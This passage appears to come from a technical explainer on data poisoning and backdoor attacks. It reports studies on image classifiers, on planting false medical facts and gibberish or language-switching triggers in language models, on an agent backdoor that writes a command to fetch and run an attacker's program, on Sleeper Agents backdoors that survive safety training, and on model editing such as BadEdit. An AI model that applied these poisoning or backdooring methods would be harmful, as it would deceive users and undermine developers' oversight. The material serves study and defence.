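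This approach is called gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss on the attacker's chosen label. The first condition is demanding because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of weights, while the victim's training passes through many others. But in their measurements, the alignment stayed positive throughout a poisoned training run, whereas during clean training it was consistently negative after the early phase.

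Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, when the attacker could alter up to 1% of the training images and change each colour value by at most 16/255. The feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same test. Each result covers ten randomly chosen targets, with eight newly trained models per target.

The attack also worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training photographs. With a budget of 0.05% and a limit of 8/255, it succeeded 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier attack on models trained from scratch, would have needed more than 500 days on one graphics processor to prepare a poisoned ImageNet, while their method needed less than four hours.

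A test on a closed commercial system was less successful. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing its design. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but was the top prediction in only one. They used a single target and allowed larger changes to the images, so the result is weak evidence either way about closed systems in general.

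They found no effective defence that preserved accuracy. Filters that look for unusual training examples did little better than guessing, because the poisoned examples were distributed like clean data. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one example, could reduce the attack's success rate to below 15%, but it lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

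### The same attacks under other conditions

These success rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created the original conditions for several attacks, then changed one thing at a time, running 100 trials for each result.

Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in a version of its original setting. The rate dropped to 51% when the victim network was trained with the most common method for image networks and with standard data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. The attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network with a different design from the one used to make the poisons, and 7% of the time when the target picture was flipped from left to right.

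The last result matters for any target that a camera photographs. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a security system to pass one particular piece of luggage, but the bag won't look identical in every scan. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) tried gradient matching on a species of bird, using different photographs to make the poison and to test it, and had a success rate of 39.06%. Their own attack, designed for such variation, improved on gradient matching by 20.95% on average across four networks and two sets of images, so differences between photographs won't protect models permanently. Dana's bank has even less protection, because a loan form contains the same numbers every time the model reads it.

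Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some "clean-label" poisons were visibly damaged, including a picture of a cat that one attack had made unrecognisable. They therefore built a common benchmark that limits every change to 8/255. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10. Bullseye polytope is a later form of feature collision that surrounds the target with several poisons.

| Attack | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
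|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

No attack was best in every setting. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32% when the victim trained from scratch.

Poisoning succeeds much more often when the attacker knows the victim's network design. The 26% in the table is an average over three designs, with poisons made for only one of them. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of this benchmark, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on the design used to make the poisons, 36% on a similar one and 8% on a third. Poisons made for all three designs together succeeded 35% of the time on the third, so keeping the design secret helps less if the attacker can guess the likely designs.

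The size of the training set also affects how often attacks succeed, even when the poisoned share stays the same. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the share at 1% and varied the number of images, success rates changed with no consistent trend. Results from two studies that both poison 1% of their training data may therefore not be comparable.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the first 100 airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to make models misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, using gradient matching with a 1% budget. For each of the 900 pairs of picture and chosen class, they trained eight models from different random starting points and counted how many gave the attacker's answer.

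The average success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs were close to it. The attack worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairs, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. An attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified may therefore have nearly certain success or rather poor odds, and can't tell which from the average. Even eight successes in eight trials don't establish certainty, because a pair with a true success rate of 90% would produce that result 43% of the time.

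All these figures come from attacks in which the attacker knows the clean training data, the network's design and the training method. The attacker also replaces clean images with altered copies, which is easier than only adding new ones. Xu and colleagues chose this setting to measure the strongest threat.

Their explanation for the differences is that some pictures are close to a border between classes even without an attack. To measure this, they train clean models and record whether each one classifies the picture correctly after every epoch, a full pass through the training data. The share of correct answers is the picture's ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

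$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\}$$

Here $y_t$ is the correct label, $M$ is the number of training runs and $N$ is the number of epochs in each run. The term after the sums is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With 100 runs of 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, the score averages over 4,000 predictions. If the models classify a picture correctly from early in training in almost every run, its EPA is close to 1.

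The attack succeeded more often on pictures with a lower EPA. For a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, it succeeded 22.22% of the time across all nine chosen classes. The success rate was 90.28% for a car with an EPA of 0.6775 and 98.61% for one with an EPA of 0.0275. In the full experiment of 72,000 attacks, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% on the low-EPA pictures.

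A clean model often gets the low-scoring pictures wrong anyway, as with the car whose EPA was 0.0275, which leaves the attacker little to do. Two further tests suggest that this only partly explains why low scorers are easier to flip. In the first, Xu and colleagues retrained only the last layer and attacked only pictures that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. The bullseye attack still succeeded on 94.7% of the low scorers and 49.8% of the high scorers. In the second, they attacked airplanes that a fully trained clean model recognised with more than 98% confidence. Pictures with an average EPA of 0.9955 changed to "bird" 46.8% of the time, while pictures with an average of 0.9249 did so 90.5% of the time, a difference that could not be predicted from the finished model's confidence.

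The gap between easy and hard targets also depends on the budget. This table gives the success rates for pictures of dogs.

| Poison budget | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

The score separates the pictures well at a budget of 0.1%, but it is of little use at 1%, where nearly every dog is an easy target. More poison doesn't always make up for a hard target. In another test, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on ten low-scoring pictures with a budget of 0.1%. On ten high-scoring pictures, it took fifty times as much poison, a budget of 5%, to get about the same success rate, 72.5%.

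EPA is a limited forecast of an attack's success. Among 200 randomly chosen pictures from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it is much better at identifying the extremes than at ranking ordinary pictures. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching against one chosen class succeeded 25% of the time on the lowest-scoring pictures and 65.6% on the highest-scoring ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had too few examples of each class to learn them steadily.

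### Estimating the risk without an attack

EPA gives each picture one score, regardless of which wrong label the attacker wants. But in the experiment, average success on ship pictures ranged from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore offer two other measures that account for the chosen label.

The poisoning distance $\delta$ is the size of the smallest single gradient step on a clean model's weights that flips its prediction for the target. The step is taken in the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the chosen wrong label. For ships, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.085 for the easiest. The hardest label also had the greater distance in seven of the other nine classes, but the order was reversed for cats and horses.

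The budget lower bound $\tau$ is the minimum share of poison an attacker would need for training to settle at the weights from the end of that step. Training settles where the pushes from all the examples cancel out. An earlier theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu limits how hard any one poisoned example can push against the clean data, so the clean data's own push determines this minimum. For airplanes and their hardest label, the average bound was 0.237%, or about 119 of the 50,000 training images.

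This bound applies to one set of weights that gives the wrong answer. Other weights might give the same wrong answer with less poison, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the prediction is safe. A guarantee has to cover every possible attack within the budget, as a certificate does.

A defender can use the measures to decide which inputs need more care. Xu and colleagues suggest checking the most vulnerable ones by hand, comparing several models' predictions for them, or protecting them with certified defences. For inputs without a known correct label, such as new loan applications, a variant of EPA uses the label the models predict most often. Calculating the poisoning distance requires only a clean model's weights and takes 1.3 seconds in total for a picture's nine wrong labels.

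The weakness of this approach is that it needs a clean model. A bank that suspects its training data can't simply train one, although it might have an older model or a smaller set of verified records. The same scores could also help an attacker choose an easy target. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the added risk small, because an attacker could already find easy targets by trying many attacks.

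They also recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets, since an average over random ones can make an attack look more powerful than it is. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but if an attacker doesn't mind which input fails, a system's risk depends on its most vulnerable predictions. For example, a fraud ring that could send any of a hundred applicants to a bank would choose the one whose prediction is easiest to flip.

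### False medical facts in a language model

A language model learns to predict the next word in its training text, so a poisoner can attack it with just false statements in that text and doesn't need to match a picture to a label. The target is also usually broader than a single input, because people can ask about the same subject in many ways.

Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025) tested such an attack by inserting AI-generated false medical articles into The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one experiment used 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% while scores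 on standard language benchmarks did not change. The most popular public benchmarks for medical models also failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's senior researcher, Eric Oermann, works.

The effect is modest, and it might be smaller for ordinary patients' questions, because Artsi and colleagues describe the test questions as adversarial. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at the same level of poisoning. This doesn't conflict with the 4.8% increase, because TechSpot's figure is a share of all answers and includes some errors that would have occurred without any poison.

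A 0.001% share of The Pile can still matter because most of the dataset has nothing to do with vaccines. The false articles compete mainly with other text about vaccines, and they make up a much larger share of the text on that subject. The B point at 4.2 had a similar advantage, since it only had to be closer to the target than the other six points were.

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning the same share of the training data of LLaMA 2, an open language model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, but they did not carry out the attack. An attacker would also need to get the articles into the training data. Artsi and colleagues note that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from web sources that nobody moderates.

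As a defence, Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though roughly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. It examines only the answers, so a hospital could use it without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the model.

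## How does a hidden trigger make a model fail on demand?

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer for one input, which the attacker has to pick before training. An attacker who wants to cause the same failure repeatedly, on inputs that don't exist yet, can plant a backdoor instead.

Suppose the bank hires a contractor to train its loan model, and the contractor secretly makes the model approve every application for an amount that ends in 37 dollars. Most people ask for round sums, so the bank's 10,000 test forms probably contain no such amount, and the model's accuracy is still 92%. Dana buys the secret from the contractor, asks for $20,037 and gets her loan. Anyone else who buys the secret can do the same.

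### A rule with two conditions

Let $f$ be the model that honest training would have produced and $f_b$ the model with the backdoor. $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ is the attacker's chosen output, which researchers call the payload. A backdoor meets two conditions:

$$f_b(x) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_b(T(x)) = t \qquad \text{for nearly every ordinary input } x$$

Researchers measure accuracy on clean inputs to check that the model still behaves normally without the trigger, and they measure the attack success rate to check that the trigger produces the output the attacker wants. Some also test inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it, because a backdoor that activates by accident is likely to attract attention.

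Targeted poisoning works only on the target input and very similar ones, while a backdoor can work on any input that contains the trigger. Like evasion, a backdoor usually requires some control over the input at the time of use. But evasion exploits a weakness the model already has, so the attacker must search for a change to the input that works. With a backdoor, the attacker decides before training which change will work and can choose one that looks innocent.

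### Why clean data may not get in the way

A small example shows why a backdoor may need few poisoned records. Suppose the loan model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a score, so that a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. One feature equals 1 if the amount ends in 37 and 0 otherwise, and its weight starts at zero. The model trains on each record once, one at a time.

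In a clean record, this feature is 0. Its weight has no effect on the score, so training on clean records does not change it, however many there are. Each poisoned record contains the trigger and the label "repaid". If its other features add up to −2, the model gives it a score of 0.12, and training raises the trigger's weight in proportion to the shortfall of 0.88. With a step size of 0.1, the first poisoned record adds 0.088. Later steps are smaller because the score rises, but if the other weights stay fixed, the trigger's weight passes 2 after about 30 poisoned records. The model then approves a form that it would have refused without the trigger.

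Thirty records have this effect whether the training set holds 10,000 records or a million. A neural network has no separate weight for the trigger, so clean examples also change the weights that the backdoor depends on and can weaken it. Only experiments can show how far the simple result holds for large models.

### Road signs and faces

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied a dishonest contractor who trains a network for a customer. The customer specifies the network's design and accepts the trained network if it does well on test data that the contractor has never seen. The contractor can change anything about the training, including the data and labels.

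One experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a small bright mark in a corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another, researchers trained a network to make that mistake when the mark was present. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. On marked digits, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

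Gu and colleagues then trained detectors to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Three had backdoors, each triggered by a different sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With the stickers present, they labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor, so one of the backdoors noticeably reduced accuracy. Gu and colleagues also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This test on one sign shows only that the attack can work outdoors. Unlike the stickers in Eykholt and colleagues' evasion attack, the sticky note didn't need a carefully calculated pattern.

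Many companies download a trained network and adapt it to their own task. To imitate this, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, was 70.2% accurate on signs with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived. This test measured lost accuracy, which is easier to cause than a specific answer chosen by the attacker.

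*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who can only add examples to the training set and knows neither the network's design nor the other data. The attacker targets a face-recognition system of the kind that might unlock a door for certain employees. The system was trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

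In one attack, the trigger was a particular photograph of a face. Chen and colleagues added five slightly noisy copies of the photograph to the training data, labelled as someone else. In all ten repetitions, the system gave the false name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on clean faces was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poison. This attack is on the border between a backdoor and targeted poisoning, and resembles the crude method of adding a copy of Dana's form with a false label. The test was easy because the new copies differed from the poison only by faint noise.

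A second attack used a pair of glasses as the trigger. With 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the collection, the system gave the attacker's chosen name to around 90% of the faces to which Chen and colleagues had digitally added the glasses. Different glasses never set off the backdoor. When the glasses were only faintly visible in the poisoned images, 57 images gave a success rate above 90% for one design but only 7.25% for another that covered less of the face.

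Real glasses were less reliable. Five volunteers were photographed wearing them from five angles, and each person's photographs were used to test a system trained without any images of that person. With one pair of sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave complete success for two of the volunteers, but even 200 were not enough for the other three.

### How many documents does it take?

Much of the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier experiments, the attacker usually controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which suggests that the attack gets harder as models grow.

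Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. In each of these eight settings, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three runs for each number.

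The trigger was a fixed string meant to make the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues detected the gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed at every size with 100. With 250, the increase was above 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text.

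Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its training from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chatbot, to switch languages, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

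These results mostly fit the loan example, in which clean records had no effect on the trigger's weight. But after the poisoning stopped, more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Three versions that started close to 100% success weakened at different rates, and Souly and colleagues could not explain why. Clean training also made one backdoored model less likely to react to strings that merely resembled the trigger, so its backdoor became more precise as it weakened.

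The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour measured at the end of pretraining, and isn't a general minimum. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, since in its analysis poisoning scales with different exponents in different regimes.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested a harmless backdoor deliberately planted in Apertus, a family of open models. Their pretraining text includes 50 conversations, repeated twice, that pair a trigger with replies in German. In early tests, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues suspect that there were too few examples, which would fit the failures Souly and colleagues saw with 100 documents.

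### What happens inside the model

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. Training seemed to have produced a small detector for the trigger.

Language models may work differently. Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted triggers that make the model continue English text in French or German. These triggers work up to 99% of the time. Earlier research traced how the French trigger works in the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers gather information from the trigger's words at the position of its last word. The middle layers carry that signal forward, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. The model mostly reuses the parts it already needs for writing French.

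Antoun and colleagues then broke the model's internal activity down into many simpler features. Some of these identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features did control the language. Strengthening one of them made the model continue in French on up to 95% of prompts without the trigger, although the best result for German was far lower. A feature that reveals a backdoor may therefore be useless for removing it.

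### Does a backdoor survive post-training?

A pretrained language model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, and in preference training, it learns which of two answers people prefer. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Each step changes the weights and could erase a backdoor, even if nobody knows it is there.

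The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that they tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (a form of preference training) and adversarial training, and that the backdoors could persist through all three. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best at removing them, especially in smaller models.

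Adversarial training looks for inputs on which a model misbehaves and trains the model to behave well on them. If these inputs don't contain the real trigger, the model can learn to tell real triggers from false ones and keep the backdoor. The survey reports that this happened in some cases. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models learned to conceal the behaviour. The survey's wording is safer, because better recognition of the trigger is enough to explain the result.

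*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about the threat from an outsider who can only publish web pages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, when few attackers would have access.

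Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison into pretraining. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and followed this with clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tested each of four attacks separately:

| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
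| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product or false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. The attack on safety training failed, in contrast to the result in *Sleeper Agents*, but its trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining for their design, may have been too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour.

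Other experiments found that clean post-training can suppress a backdoor. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training for their language-switching models by teaching them to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Clean preference training then reduced its success rate to near zero at every size. The researchers describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, so some of it may remain in the weights even when its success rate is low.

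*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning weakened an ordinary backdoor in AI agents but did not remove it. The backdoor at first worked on every triggered input. After clean fine-tuning, it worked on 8% of them in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Later reinforcement learning did not consistently lower these rates further, and in one test on the largest model the rate rose from 6% to 12%. The cause of that rise is unknown, and the rise may not be reproducible.

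The results depend on the behaviour, when the attacker planted it and what the later training covers. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer in English directly counters a backdoor that makes it answer in German. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model what to do after a string that nobody writes, so it does less to remove a gibberish backdoor. This would explain much of the pattern, although none of these experiments tested it directly.

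### Triggers that nobody has to plant

Besides strange strings, text triggers can be based on sentence structure, writing style, punctuation, strings that vary with the input, or discussion of events after a model's release. Souly and colleagues list published examples of each. They point out that a trigger based on how people write could single out users from a particular social group. Such a backdoor would resemble a subpopulation attack.

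*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of trigger. The first, a rare string, never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to get it into something the agent reads, such as a web page. The second, a natural trigger, is a family of ordinary strings that already appear in some users' requests, so the attacker doesn't need any access at the time of use.

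The backdoor in this study also does something more serious than produce gibberish. The agents turn a user's request into computer commands, and the backdoor makes them write one that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the designs of the open Qwen3 family. Every model received the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poison. Post-training contained no poison and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers then gave each agent about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and ran each request 32 times. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

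| Parameters | Natural trigger, single try | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

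Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success. This is reasonable if the attacker doesn't mind which victim is hit. For a user who makes one request, the relevant figure is the single-try rate, which is still about one in two for the natural trigger at 4 billion parameters.

Comparing the two measures also shows that the risk is spread unevenly over requests. If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% of requests would produce the payload at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so a small group of requests accounted for most of the successes.

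The control tests link the behaviour to the poison. Models trained without poison never produced the payload, and poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on similar tasks without the trigger. The natural trigger worked just as well with strings of the same kind that had never appeared in the poisoned text. Hu and colleagues counted the commands the agents wrote and did not run them, but an AI judge rated 98.5% of the commands set off by the natural trigger as ones that would work. Scores on ordinary tasks were about the same with and without the poison.

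The backdoor worked more often after post-training. For the natural trigger at 4 billion parameters, the 32-try rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed it by less than two percentage points. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Fine-tuning teaches it that format, which allows the backdoor to take effect.

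The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. All these figures come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the highest average after post-training was 3.2% in 32 tries. A poisoning experiment may therefore fail more because of how the poison was worded than because the model is hard to poison.

### Are larger models easier to attack?

Souly and colleagues found that the attack worked about equally well at every size, while Hu and colleagues found that success rose with size. The two studies asked different questions:

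| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Training text | Grows with the model | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Poison | Same number of documents, so a smaller share for larger models | Same share and same number of documents |
| Payload | Gibberish | One particular working command |
| Point of measurement | End of pretraining | After post-training |

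In Souly and colleagues' experiment, larger models also saw more clean text. Souly and colleagues mention that large models may learn rare patterns more easily while the extra clean text weakens those patterns a little, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, which would make an advantage of size easier to see. However, their smallest model received about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest only 25, so the models also differed in how far their training had gone relative to their capacity.

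The payload probably matters too. Even a small model can produce gibberish, but writing a particular command correctly in the middle of an agent's task is harder, and larger models may be better at it. Hu and colleagues instead propose that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

Their measurements after pretraining can be compared with those of Souly and colleagues, who stopped at that stage. From the smallest model to the largest, the 32-try averages were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% for the natural trigger, and 0.4%, 1.1% and 0.4% for the rare string. The steady rise with size appeared only after fine-tuning. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a backdoor could be equally easy to plant at every size and still be more effective in a larger finished agent.

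For the harder payload, 250 documents were not enough. Hu and colleagues ran one test in each of five settings: all three model sizes with the natural trigger, and the two smaller sizes with the rare string. Success after post-training was 0% in every run. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model produced the payload for 1.4% of requests with the rare string when given 32 tries per request. With 50,000 documents, it did so for only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

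Such figures can differ so much between runs that it is hard to draw any rule from them about the number of documents for this payload. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens. The three runs of the same size in the main experiment averaged only 4.0%, even though they had about ten times as much poison as the run that reached 20.8%.

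Other studies give mixed evidence on model size. Zhang and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text and the same share of poison, and only the attack that leaks private text clearly became stronger in larger models. In the experiment on agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor least in the 7-billion-parameter model, where it still worked on 20% of triggered inputs.

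These results don't establish what would happen in a frontier model, which is far larger than any model tested. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters. Many commercial developers also train on carefully selected text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on a backdoor is unknown. Neither study tested a payload that adapts to its circumstances, such as a subtle flaw written to fit whatever program a coding agent is editing.

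Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones survive. The developers of Apertus and Gaperon have already planted some, though in much smaller models.

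## Can one answer be changed by editing a finished model?

A poisoner can change the weights only through training and has to guess the effect, while someone who can write to the finished model file can change them directly. Suppose an engineer at the bank wants to get Dana's loan approved as a favour. In a linear loan model, a larger weight on years in the current job might do it, but it would also raise the score of every other applicant with a steady job. A precise edit requires a part of the model that affects the result for Dana and hardly anyone else. Simple formulas rarely have such a part, but large language models often do.

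### Editing as a repair

A language model trained a few years ago may still name Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor instead of Friedrich Merz. Retraining a model to correct one fact is expensive, so researchers developed model editing, which changes a chosen fact in the model by altering a small part of its weights.

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of editing, compares editing with ordinary fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and can change every weight, while ROME, a widely used editing method, takes one example and changes at most 1% of the weights. After editing with ROME, GPT2-XL, an older language model, gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded.

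Editing works because some layers of a language model behave a little like a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers $k$, called a key, that represents the subject of the text, and returns a value $v$ that steers the answer. In the simplest kind of edit, replacing $v$ with a new value $v^*$ changes the output for any other key $q$ by:

$$\frac{k \cdot q}{k \cdot k}\,(v^* - v)$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. Suppose a positive output makes the model answer that insulin treats high blood sugar, and a negative output makes it answer low blood sugar. An edit changes the output for one question by −2, from +1 to −1. If the outputs for other questions also start at +1, the output for a rephrased question with an overlap of 0.9 changes by −1.8 to −0.8, so the answer flips too. The output for a loosely related question with an overlap of 0.3 only drops to +0.4,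 so the answer stays the same. The output for a question with no overlap doesn't change.

This calculation works equally well for true and false answers. A good repair leaves other answers unchanged, which is also what an attacker wants. Attackers can also plant backdoors this way. Youssef and colleagues report that one such method, BadEdit, needed as few as 15 poisoned examples and two minutes, and that its backdoors survived later fine-tuning.

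### A thousand false medical facts

The most detailed test of false facts comes from medicine. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, altered about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in a single layer. That is about 66 million weights in a model with 6 billion. They tested 1,025 false biomedical statements on four open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. Another language model wrote the test items, and a doctor who checked 50 of them found 47 fully consistent with the intended false statement.

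The clearest figures are in an earlier version of the study, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023), *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, which used 1,038 statements and one model, GPT-J:

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| False completion more likely than the true one | 2.41% | 99.7% |
| The same, with the prompt rephrased | 3.89% | 95.0% |
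| Text on related questions moved towards the false statement | not applicable | 79.8% |
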